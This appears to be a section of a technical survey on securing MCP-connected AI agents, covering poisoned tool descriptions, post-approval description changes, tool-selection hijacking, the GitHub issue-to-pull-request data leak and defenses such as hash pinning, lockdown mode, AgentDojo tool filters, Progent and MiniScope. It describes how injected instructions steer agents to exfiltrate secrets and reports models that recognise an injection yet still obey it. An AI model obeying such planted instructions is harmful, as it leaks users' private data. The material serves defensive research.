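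Malicious instructions written for attacks through tool outputs had almost no effect when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox descriptions. A model receives a description before it has any reason to act on it, so the description also has to specify when its instruction applies. *MCP-ITP* (2026) has since automated writing poisoned descriptions for tools that the model never calls, with success rates of up to 84.2%.

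### Results from 2026

MCPTox examined the tool calls that models wrote but did not run them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, also ran the tools. They planted a secret in a folder the agent could read and logged any request to an address that stood in for the attacker's. Their tests, from July 22 to 24, 2026, combined 45 attacks with 18 models and 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's plain interface).

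Overall, 22.9% of the valid runs were vulnerable, but models differed widely:

| Model | Vulnerable runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A run counted as vulnerable if the agent read the planted file or made a call containing the attacker's address, even if no data left the machine. In 742 runs (8.1%), the log contained a request to that address, and 255 of those requests (2.8% of all valid runs) included the secret. These two figures understate the danger because in another 1,067 runs the agent called one of the attacker's own tools, which in this experiment only recorded the call.

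Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Mistral's models fit that pattern, since Large 3 did worse than Large 2, but Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable far less often than Sonnet 4.5. A model's vulnerability probably depends more on what its developer trains it to resist than on its general ability.

Results from different tests are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in this test, so progress since 2025 doesn't fully explain the newest models' low figures. All 45 attacks also build on published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data. An attacker will use whichever description works best against a given model, so the average understates the risk.

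A model can recognize an attack and still obey it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten vulnerable runs, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

The frameworks added almost no protection. None of them inspects tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and eight of the eleven had vulnerability rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, close to the plain interface's 25.3%. AG2's rate was only 4.6%, because its tool executor rarely completed the outgoing call. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, like the agents described in the previous section. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models' safety training carries over less well to this format.

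Attackers have begun to use poisoned descriptions outside the laboratory. In February 2026, security researchers found a self-spreading attack called SANDWORM_MODE in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, describes malicious packages whose names imitated popular ones. The packages stole passwords directly, and they also installed an MCP server on the victim's computer and registered it with AI coding assistants. According to SC Media, the targets included Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, and the descriptions of the server's three tools told the assistant to collect login keys and other secrets. The malware was already running on the machine by then, so the poisoned tools gave it a second way to steal data.

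In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that attackers had used tool poisoning against a growing range of business agents that year. The company named no victims and did not say how many attacks there were.

### Scanning descriptions and separating servers

A host can scan each description for suspicious text before it exposes the tool. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, and the wording check alone caught all 20. The attacks it missed included some phrased as company policy, some in other languages and some that put the instruction outside the description.

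The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public MCP servers, or 7.2%. At that rate, GitHub's server, with about 90 tools, would cause six or seven false alarms. Six of the nine mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to explain which of two file readers to use. Good documentation often refers to other tools in this way, as shadowing attacks also do. The length check also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to write at least three or four sentences for each tool.

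Alfred and Bob (2026) report better results on an easier test. In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, they describe a scanner that caught all 20 attacks they planted and flagged none of the 42 real tools on their own servers. But they wrote the attacks themselves, and 42 tools are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of tools would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of the 42.

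People reviewing tool descriptions on an approval screen may not see everything the model receives. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) sent eight kinds of attack through real MCP connections. A simple keyword filter missed four of them, and one of those four was also invisible to a human reviewer because it used characters that screens don't display. Rashidi recommends that approval screens mark such characters or that hosts reject text containing them.

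Rashidi tested whether the text would reach a model, but not whether the model would follow it. When Shaikh and Montaruli tried attacks hidden by character encoding, none of 209 runs succeeded. This is somewhat reassuring about the models they tested, but removing invisible characters is still worthwhile because it is easy and ordinary tool descriptions have little need for them.

Separating servers limits the damage when a poisoned description gets past these checks. In the email example, the host could run the adding tool in a separate agent with its own context and no access to email. The main agent would receive the sum but not the description. This requires extra model calls and is awkward when a task alternates between the two servers' tools. The separate agent's answer could also contain an injected instruction, so the host should accept only a number from it.

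Invariant Labs recommended stricter boundaries between servers in 2025, but Shaikh and Montaruli's results cover only a narrow form of such boundaries. Pydantic AI, a Python framework, refuses to register two tools with the same name from different servers. This blocked the 14 attacks that reused a trusted tool's name and largely explains the framework's 16.6% vulnerability rate. It did not block descriptions that only mention another server's tool.

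The rule also stops a user from connecting two legitimate servers that both have a tool called `search`. Adding the server's name to each tool's name, as in `github_search`, avoids the clash. For five of the other frameworks, the researchers' own test code kept the malicious tool whenever two names collided, because the framework would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. So their results for those frameworks may overstate the risk from duplicate names.

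### Descriptions written to win selection

With tool search, an attacker can write a description that the search is likely to return and the model is likely to choose. The agent then sends its request, and any private data in it, to the attacker's tool.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built a system called ToolHijacker that writes such descriptions automatically. It has no access to the target's catalog, search program or model, so it practices on substitutes. The researchers added one malicious tool to a library of 199 tools and to another of 9,650. For each library they chose seven kinds of task and worded each in 100 different ways. These are the shares of requests for which the model picked the malicious tool, using the version of ToolHijacker that writes ordinary sentences:

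| Model | 199 tools | 9,650 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.6% |

Without the attack, each of these models chose a suitable tool at least 96% of the time.

One part of ToolHijacker's description gets the search to return the tool, by resembling the requests that users are likely to make. The other part persuades the model. Shi and colleagues tested each part separately on one task with GPT-4o:

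| Description | Search returned it | Model picked it, overall | Model picked it when returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Only the part written for the search | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the part written for the model | 65% | 63% | 97% |

Shortening the list of search results gives little protection. When the researchers cut it from the usual five tools to one, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

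Existing defenses against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to ignore injected instructions, still left success rates of 99.7% and 96.7% on the smaller library. Shi and colleagues also tried three detectors on the seven malicious descriptions in each library. The best one, which uses a language model to measure how unlikely each stretch of text is, caught one of the seven in the smaller library and none in the larger one. Detectors have little to find because the descriptions read like advertisements for a useful tool and contain no out-of-place command.

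ToolHijacker's targets date from 2024 or earlier, and its searches compared meanings, whereas Anthropic's built-in tool search matches words. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related problem, whether a model will call an extra tool that appears during a run. The tools were added through WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. When the malicious tool had a persuasive description, GPT-5.4 called it in 78% of tests, Gemini 2.5 in 62% and Claude Opus in 38%.

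The tool's name also mattered. The three models averaged 59% when the tool had a persuasive description and a name that collided with an existing tool's, but only 17% when the name did not collide. A business-like name without a persuasive description still reached 39%. With a neutral name and description, no model called the tool. The 39% result contradicts the conclusion in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* that the attack needs both the name and the description.

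The most dependable defense is to control who can add tools to the catalog, since a search can't return a malicious tool that isn't in it. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved publishers and to turn on only the tools each agent needs. For a sensitive job, the developer can also name the one tool that may do it. For example, the developer could have the `acme/shop` agent delete branches only through the code host's own server, whatever a search returns. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes tool search attractive, and it doesn't protect against an approved publisher that turns malicious.

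### Changes after approval

Cursor once asked users to approve each MCP server only the first time they opened a project that used it. The project's settings gave each server a name and a command that started it, but Cursor tied the user's approval to the name and never checked whether the command had changed. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), named after the flaw's number in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities, showed how an attacker could exploit this.

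The attacker needed permission to change files in a shared project. They would add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with a malicious one. Cursor ran the new command without asking whenever the colleague opened the project. The attack didn't depend on the model's behavior, because Cursor itself started the program.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it on July 29 in version 1.3. Any change to a server's settings, even an added space, now requires a new approval. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities. Tenable, a security company, rates its severity 7.2 out of 10 and reports no attacks that exploited it before disclosure.

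The fix covers the command that starts a server but not the tool descriptions that the server sends afterwards. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of the remaining danger. A finance team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. Later, an update changes a tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the new description, collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server, while still giving the analyst a normal answer.

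A host can detect both kinds of change by pinning what the user approved. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, which comes out different if even one character changes. In outline, the two ways of recording an approval are:

```python
def approved_by_name(server, tool):
    return (server, tool["name"]) in approved

def approved_by_hash(server, tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
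    digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
    return approved.get((server, tool["name"])) == digest
```

The old version of Cursor worked like `approved_by_name`. With `approved_by_hash`, the changed description in Microsoft's example would no longer match the approved hash, and the host could keep the tool hidden until someone reviewed it.

The host should make this comparison every time it fetches the tool list, before it exposes any tools to the model. If it waited until the model called the tool, the new description would already be in the context and could have misdirected the model's use of another tool. The host also shouldn't rely on the server to announce changes, because a malicious server can omit the announcement.

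MCP doesn't require any of this. In Rashidi's tests with three server libraries, the protocol never forced a new approval after a tool's definition changed. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined stores hashes of descriptions or compares old descriptions with new ones.

Pinning has limits even where a host adds it:

- If the description is malicious when the user first approves it, the host stores the hash of a malicious description, as Alfred and Bob acknowledge about their own scanner.
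- A remote server can change the program behind a tool while leaving its schema the same.
- Harmless edits also require approval, and users who receive many such requests may stop reading them. Showing only the words that changed would make each request quicker to check.

A publisher can attach a cryptographic signature to each tool definition, which lets the host verify that the definition came from that publisher and wasn't altered on the way. ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, combines tool definitions with OAuth for this purpose. Signing makes it harder for an impostor to offer a tool under a trusted company's name. But, as Rashidi points out, a properly registered tool can still have a malicious description. In Microsoft's example, the update came from the server's own developer, who could have signed it. A host that accepted every signed update automatically would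 be less safe than one that pinned hashes.

Developers of MCP software disagree with the researchers about who should do these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them. The developers of MCP's official software kit replied that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, said of its library, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers themselves.

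They are right that a general-purpose library can't reliably distinguish a malicious description from a helpful one, as the scanner's results show. But a library can detect that a description has changed without judging its content, and it could report the change to the host. Reviewing tool calls is also a weak substitute for checking descriptions when the harmful call looks like the one the user wanted.

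### What activation changes

Keeping a tool group inactive defends against poisoned descriptions, even in a toolkit such as AgentScope 1.x, whose dispatcher would still run the hidden tools if called.

Some of a supplier's text may still get through. Suppose the agent for `acme/shop` can send email and also has an inactive `shipping` group, with 12 tools from an outside company. How much of that company's text reaches the model depends on how the host presents the group:

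| What the host shows | Text from the shipping company in the context |
|---|---|
| A group summary written by the shop's developer | None |
| A group summary written by the shipping company | The summary |
| A list of the names of deferred tools | 12 names |
| The results of one tool search | Usually up to five full schemas with Anthropic's built-in search |
| The active group | All 12 schemas |

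Developers should write group summaries themselves, because a model that uses a meta tool receives the summary of every group, including those it never activates. Names are less risky than descriptions, but the WebMCP results suggest that a name alone can lead a model to call a tool.

Activating the group adds all 12 descriptions. Even if the model needs only `track_parcel`, a poisoned description on one of the other 11 tools could redirect the shop's emails. Tool search would probably leave that tool out, but less reliably if an attacker had written its description to match common searches.

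Activating a whole group of tools is even riskier when an attack is split among them. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions an attack called ShareLock that splits its instructions across several tool descriptions. A scanner that examines one description at a time might find each one harmless. Activating the group would expose all the pieces at once, whereas a search might return only some of them. A host that scans descriptions should therefore also scan each group's combined text.

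Activation is a convenient moment for these checks because the host has the exact text that is about to enter the context. It can compare every schema in the group with its approved hash and leave out any that don't match. It can also ask the user before activating tools from a new supplier. GitHub's read-only label on `enable_toolset` gave hosts less reason to ask. GitHub wrote all the descriptions on that server, but if a server combines tools from several suppliers, the same label could result in an unfamiliar supplier's text entering the context without anyone's approval.

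A tool group can still influence the model after deactivation, because anything the model wrote while the schemas were visible stays in the conversation. This can include a plan based on a false rule, and a later summary might repeat the rule. A host that discovers a poisoned tool should remove it and start a new conversation.

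## A GitHub data leak and the limiting of tools by task

An attacker can misuse an agent without supplying a malicious tool. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an issue in a public repository could lead an agent to publish data from the user's private repositories, using only the tools of GitHub's own MCP server. The danger came from letting one agent read untrusted text, access private data and send data out, even though each tool worked as GitHub intended.

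One remedy is to limit the agent to the tools, or even the individual calls, that its current task needs. In tests on older models, such limits stopped most attacks. They are weakest when the task needs the same tool as the attack, or when the agent has to read untrusted text to determine which tools it needs.

### From a public issue to a public pull request

In the demonstration, a user had connected GitHub's server to Claude Desktop, which was running Claude 4 Opus. The user owned several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue in a public repository, so the researchers filed one that contained instructions for AI agents.

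The researchers then asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request to the public one, where anybody could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary. The researchers ran this test on demonstration repositories.

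Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so a user who read the pull request before approving it could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching them.

Invariant Labs called the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but also wrote that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. The second description is more accurate. The server had registered the tools, the model could see them, and the user's token permitted every call. A dispatcher that refused calls to hidden tools would not have stopped the attack, because it used only visible ones.

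A shorter tool list would not necessarily have helped either. The five toolsets GitHub made the default that October still include tools for reading issues, reading files and opening pull requests. Read-only mode would have blocked the pull request, but it would also have blocked any changes the user wanted.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. A developer can mark these properties on each tool group before deciding which groups an agent may use together. For an agent that helps to maintain public and private repositories, the result might look like this:

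| Group | Reads untrusted text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `public_issues`: read issues in public repositories | yes | no | no |
| `private_code`: read files in private repositories | no | yes | no |
| `public_writing`: comment and open pull requests in public repositories | no | no | yes |
| `web`: open any web address | yes | no | yes |
| `email`: read and send email | yes | yes | yes |
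| `calculator`: do arithmetic | no | no | no |

The `web` group can send data out even if it only fetches pages. The agent can put private text in the URL it requests, and the site's owner can read that URL in the server's log. A tool labeled read-only therefore isn't necessarily safe to combine with private data.

| Active groups | Could injected text cause a leak? |
|---|---|
| `public_issues`, `private_code` | No, because the agent can't send anything out |
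| `public_issues`, `public_writing` | No, because the agent has nothing private to send |
| `private_code`, `public_writing` | No, as long as only trusted people can edit the private files |
| `public_issues`, `private_code`, `public_writing` | Yes, as in the GitHub demonstration |
| `private_code`, `web` | Yes, because a web page can supply the instruction and receive the data |
| `email` | Yes, even with no other group active |

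Any two of the first three groups are safe from this attack, but all three together are not. If a host asks the user to approve each group separately, the third request looks as harmless as the first two. (Combinations that can't leak data can still do other harm. With `public_issues` and `public_writing`, injected text could make the agent post spam.)

These groups are narrower than GitHub's toolsets. The `issues` toolset has all three properties by itself, because its tools can read and write issues in any repository the token covers. To separate the properties, a developer has to divide the tools by repository as well as by type.

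Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes building such rules into business agents. Each agent would have a maximum set of powers for its role, a classifier would narrow this set to fit the current task, and company policy would rule out dangerous combinations.

### When the groups are active at different times

Deactivating a group doesn't remove what the agent has already read with it. Suppose a host tries to prevent leaks by allowing only one group at a time:

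| Step | Active group | Text in the context | Can the agent publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `private_code` | Private code | no |
| 2 | `public_issues` | Private code and a malicious issue | no |
| 3 | `public_writing` | Private code and a malicious issue | yes |

A check on the active groups would approve every step, yet the agent can leak the code at step 3. The host has to record what has entered the context and consult this record before each outgoing call:

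```python
def may_run(tool, seen):
    if tool.sends_out and {"untrusted", "private"} <= seen:
        return False
    seen.update(tool.brings_in)
    return True
```

The set `seen` starts empty in a new conversation and can only grow. By step 3 it contains both labels, so the host blocks all publishing. Replacing old messages with a summary shouldn't clear `seen`.

A shell needs a stricter rule because a single script can read a private file and send it out before the host has recorded that private data was read. The host would have to refuse shell calls with network access as soon as untrusted text arrives.

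Under this rule, an agent that has read both private code and a public issue can no longer reply to the issue, which may be its whole job. Instead of blocking the reply, the host could show the user the complete outgoing text and ask for approval. It could also give the two kinds of data to separate agents.

Invariant Labs recommends the simpler rule that an agent may work on only one repository per session. Its own security product can enforce this by comparing the owner and repository in each call with those in earlier calls. In the demonstration, the rule would have blocked the first attempt to read a private repository. But it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from a public library into a private product when a developer asks for it. And if an agent working on a private repository has a web tool from another server, the rule doesn't prevent it from sending the code to a website.

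### Lockdown mode

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced lockdown mode, an option that reduces the agent's exposure to untrusted text. With the mode on, the server shows the agent only content from people with push access when it reads public repositories. Push access is permission to change a repository's files directly, so a malicious issue from a stranger would not reach the model. According to GitHub, the restriction covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), an account of a hands-on test, describes the same push-access requirement.

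Lockdown mode would also keep the agent from seeing honest bug reports from strangers, which are the main reason many public projects have an issue tracker. It therefore suits an agent that carries out maintainers' plans better than one that sorts incoming reports. The mode filters text by who posted it, regardless of where it came from, so if a maintainer pastes a stranger's error log into a comment, the agent can read any instruction in the log. It does not filter text from other MCP servers.

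The same announcement described a filter, on by default, that removes text people can't see on GitHub's pages, such as an instruction hidden in the formatting of a code block. The request in Invariant Labs' demonstration issue was written in ordinary sentences, so this filter would probably have left it in place.

GitHub also limited what agents can send out. Since August 2025, according to GitHub, the server has checked tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and access tokens, and blocked those that contain them. This protection is on by default, but users can bypass a block. It would not have stopped the demonstrated leak, which exposed a salary and a plan to move abroad, because the check only looks for credentials.

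### Choosing tools before reading anything

GitHub's measures apply the same way to every request. Another approach is to choose the tools for each request. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version, called the tool filter, in *AgentDojo*.

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In each case, a tool returns text containing an injected instruction to the agent. A program then checks the emails, payments and other records to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

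With the tool filter, the model first reads the user's request and names the tools it will need. The program removes the others before the agent reads any outside data. For a request to summarize emails, the filter might keep only `read_email`, so the agent would have no tool for following an injected instruction to forward them. A toolkit that copies this design must also refuse calls to the removed tools.

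These were the results with GPT-4o in 2024:

| Measure | No defense | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker achieved the goal | 47.7% | 7.5% |
| The agent completed the user's task while under attack | 50.0% | 56.3% |

In a second experiment in the same paper, the attack rate without a defense was 57.7%. The filter worked well because many users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing. It did not make the agent less useful under attack, probably because fewer attacks diverted the agent from its task.

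The filter fails when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the test cases. In one banking task, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent needs a tool for sending money, and an injected instruction can use the same tool to send money to the attacker. If all the remaining successful attacks were among these cases, the attack worked in about 44% of them (7.5 divided by 17). That is close to the undefended rate, which suggests the filter gave these tasks almost no protection.

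Limiting tools by task also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the model has to read the email before choosing tools, and it may read an injected instruction in the process. Debenedetti and colleagues point out a third weakness, which AgentDojo didn't test. In a long conversation with several tasks, an injected instruction could tell the agent to wait until a later task makes the tool the attacker needs available again.

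In the GitHub demonstration, the user only asked the agent to look at open issues. A good filter would have kept the tools for reading issues and removed those for opening pull requests, which would have prevented the leak. But if the user had asked the agent to fix the issues, the agent would have needed the tools for reading files and opening pull requests. The filter works on whole tools, so it couldn't allow those tools for the public repository and block them for the private ones.

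A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, covers more tasks of this kind. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes longer shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which the agent has to plan as it goes. Some outside text contains helpful instructions, so a defense that makes the agent ignore all instructions in such text would also make it fail tasks that depend on them.

### How many tools only read

A filter like AgentDojo's gives the most protection when agents mainly read. The best evidence on how common this is comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and used a language model to sort them by what they do. Human experts agreed with the model on 81% of the labels they checked.

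| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or searches for data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyzes data or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts on something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Tools that make changes are a minority of published tools, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer. Tools for specific high-stakes jobs also became more common. For example, the number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

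Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. But an agent that installs a server with 50 tools may only ever call one of them. The count also leaves out servers that run remotely, such as the version of GitHub's server that the company hosts itself.

Even so, the trend makes filters that allow or block whole tools less effective. A browser tool can read a stranger's web page, open the user's private accounts and submit a form, so it has all three dangerous properties. Once a task needs the browser, removing other tools does little to prevent a leak. The figures for reading tools may also understate the risk, since a tool that only fetches web pages can send data out in the URL it requests.

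### Rules for individual calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits both which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass. A program between the agent and its tools checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows.

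Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the open issues in a public repository called `acme/game`. In simplified form, the rules might be:

```text
allow list_issues          when repo = "acme/game"
allow get_file_contents    when repo = "acme/game"
allow create_pull_request  when repo = "acme/game"
```

If a malicious issue contained instructions to read a private repository, the program would block the agent's call. The tool filter could only have kept `get_file_contents` for every repository or removed it altogether.

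A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. Companies, developers and users can add fixed rules, which the model's rules can't override. The model can also propose changes as the agent learns more about the task.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and sending Slack messages. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so the program blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

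The injected email could also fool the model into proposing a rule that allows `send_email`. To guard against this, the program checks each proposed change. If `A(P)` is the set of calls that the current rules `P` allow, and `P'` is the proposed replacement, the change only narrows the agent's powers when:

```text
A(P') ⊆ A(P)
```

Every other change counts as an expansion, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. A solver, a program for testing logical conditions, searches for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. If there is none, the new rules take effect immediately. Otherwise they need approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

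This guarantees that the agent gains no new powers without the user's approval, but the user can still approve one by mistake. The requests to allow Slack messages and `send_email` both come from text in an email, and the user has to recognize which one is legitimate.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First rules only, never changed | 2.5% |
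| Changes allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Careful manual review of the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Letting the rules change improved both security and task completion over keeping the first rules, even though the system approved every expansion. This is probably because most changes made the rules stricter. The 0% result assumes a user who refuses unlimited payments and recognizes a malicious address, so it doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

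On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model that writes the first rules reads the tool descriptions as well as the request, and Shi and colleagues treat this information as trustworthy. A poisoned description could therefore influence the rules before the agent acts.

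Progent also doesn't stop attacks that use only the tool calls a task requires. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, because booking the wrong hotel uses the same tool as booking the right one.

By default, Progent responds to a blocked call by telling the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This helps an honest agent recover from an injected instruction. But when the rules have wrongly blocked a necessary step, it also encourages the agent to find a way around them, which could be a problem if the agent has a shell.

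*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and because malicious tool results could cause an update to loosen those rules. The approval step in the May 2026 version largely addresses the second problem, unless the user approves every expansion automatically. The first problem remains, whether a person or a model writes the rules.

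### Permissions based on OAuth scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack have already defined, instead of relying on a model to write rules. It takes the list of operations that each scope allows from the service's public documentation. If all the operations in one scope are also in another, MiniScope treats the first as narrower.

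Before acting, the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then chooses scopes by solving a small optimization problem:

```text
minimize    the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s
subject to  every planned call has at least one chosen scope
            that allows it
```

Here `x(s)` is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope `s` and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost depends on how many operations the scope allows. Suppose a task needs to read an event and list the user's calendars. One scope covers the first call and allows 6 operations, another covers the second and allows 5, and a third covers both and allows 14. MiniScope chooses the two narrow scopes because they have a total cost of 11, compared with 14 for the broad one.

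The user can refuse the chosen scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call before forwarding it. If the agent calls a tool outside the granted scopes, the call fails even if the tool is exposed to the model.

The choice with the lowest total weight can give the agent more powers than another choice would. Suppose the two narrow scopes allowed 9 and 8 operations, with 5 in common, so that together they permitted 12. If each scope's weight is the number of operations it allows, the shared ones count twice and the pair's total is 17. MiniScope would then choose the broad scope, which permits 14.

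There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. One scope might let the agent read a calendar and edit events, while another lets it read the calendar and change who can see it. Either is enough for a task that only requires reading the calendar, and neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide which extra permission is less dangerous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique.

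When Zhu and colleagues applied their method to ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors, which link the assistants to outside services, they found six that requested more access than their tools needed:

| Connector | Operations permitted | Operations under the scopes MiniScope chose |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
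| Claude, Google storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only reading, but their permissions also covered changing and deleting emails and events. The model had no tool for deleting an email, although the access token would have allowed it.

MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took to finish a task. Having a language model choose the scopes instead took much longer, and the model often requested too much access. Even the commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the best set of scopes only 70% to 83% of the time.

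The main burden is on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious they were. A language model generated the requests, and most of the simulated users followed a fixed rule, so the figures are only a guide to how people would behave.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test MiniScope against attacks, so its security can't be compared directly with Progent's. They acknowledge that it doesn't stop an injected instruction that stays within the granted scopes. In the GitHub demonstration, MiniScope could have asked the user before the agent first read a private repository. But if the user had already granted that access for an earlier task in the same session, the agent could have leaked the data without MiniScope asking again.

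### Limits on calls in 2026

Checks on each call are not yet standard. An audit reported in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit all let developers limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent may make a particular call. A developer can remove `create_pull_request` from an agent's tools, but must add a check to restrict it to one repository.

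*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets the limit earlier. In CapScope, its system for coding agents, the host predicts what a task will need and fixes a maximum set of powers before the agent reads anything from the repository. The main agent can delegate only powers within this maximum to other agents. Because the limit is fixed first, injected text in the repository can't influence it. But the host must predict needs that a programmer might discover only after reading the code, so it may set a limit that is loose enough to leave room for attacks or too tight for the agent to finish the task.

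Other systems adjust the limit as the agent works. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step. The survey also argues that hosts should limit how much data a tool returns to the model, for example by removing sensitive fields, because choosing tools and checking arguments are not enough. In the GitHub case, a tool that returned only file names would have given the agent much less to leak.

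Most of the Progent tests used GPT-4o, and the other agent models Shi and colleagues used date from 2025, so the published attack rates are weak evidence about the newest models. Attacks on one of the 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Models such as Claude Fable 5 already resist most known attacks delivered through tool descriptions, so a policy may prevent fewer additional attacks than it did with GPT-4o. However, a rule that blocks access to private repositories works the same way whether or not the model detects the attack.

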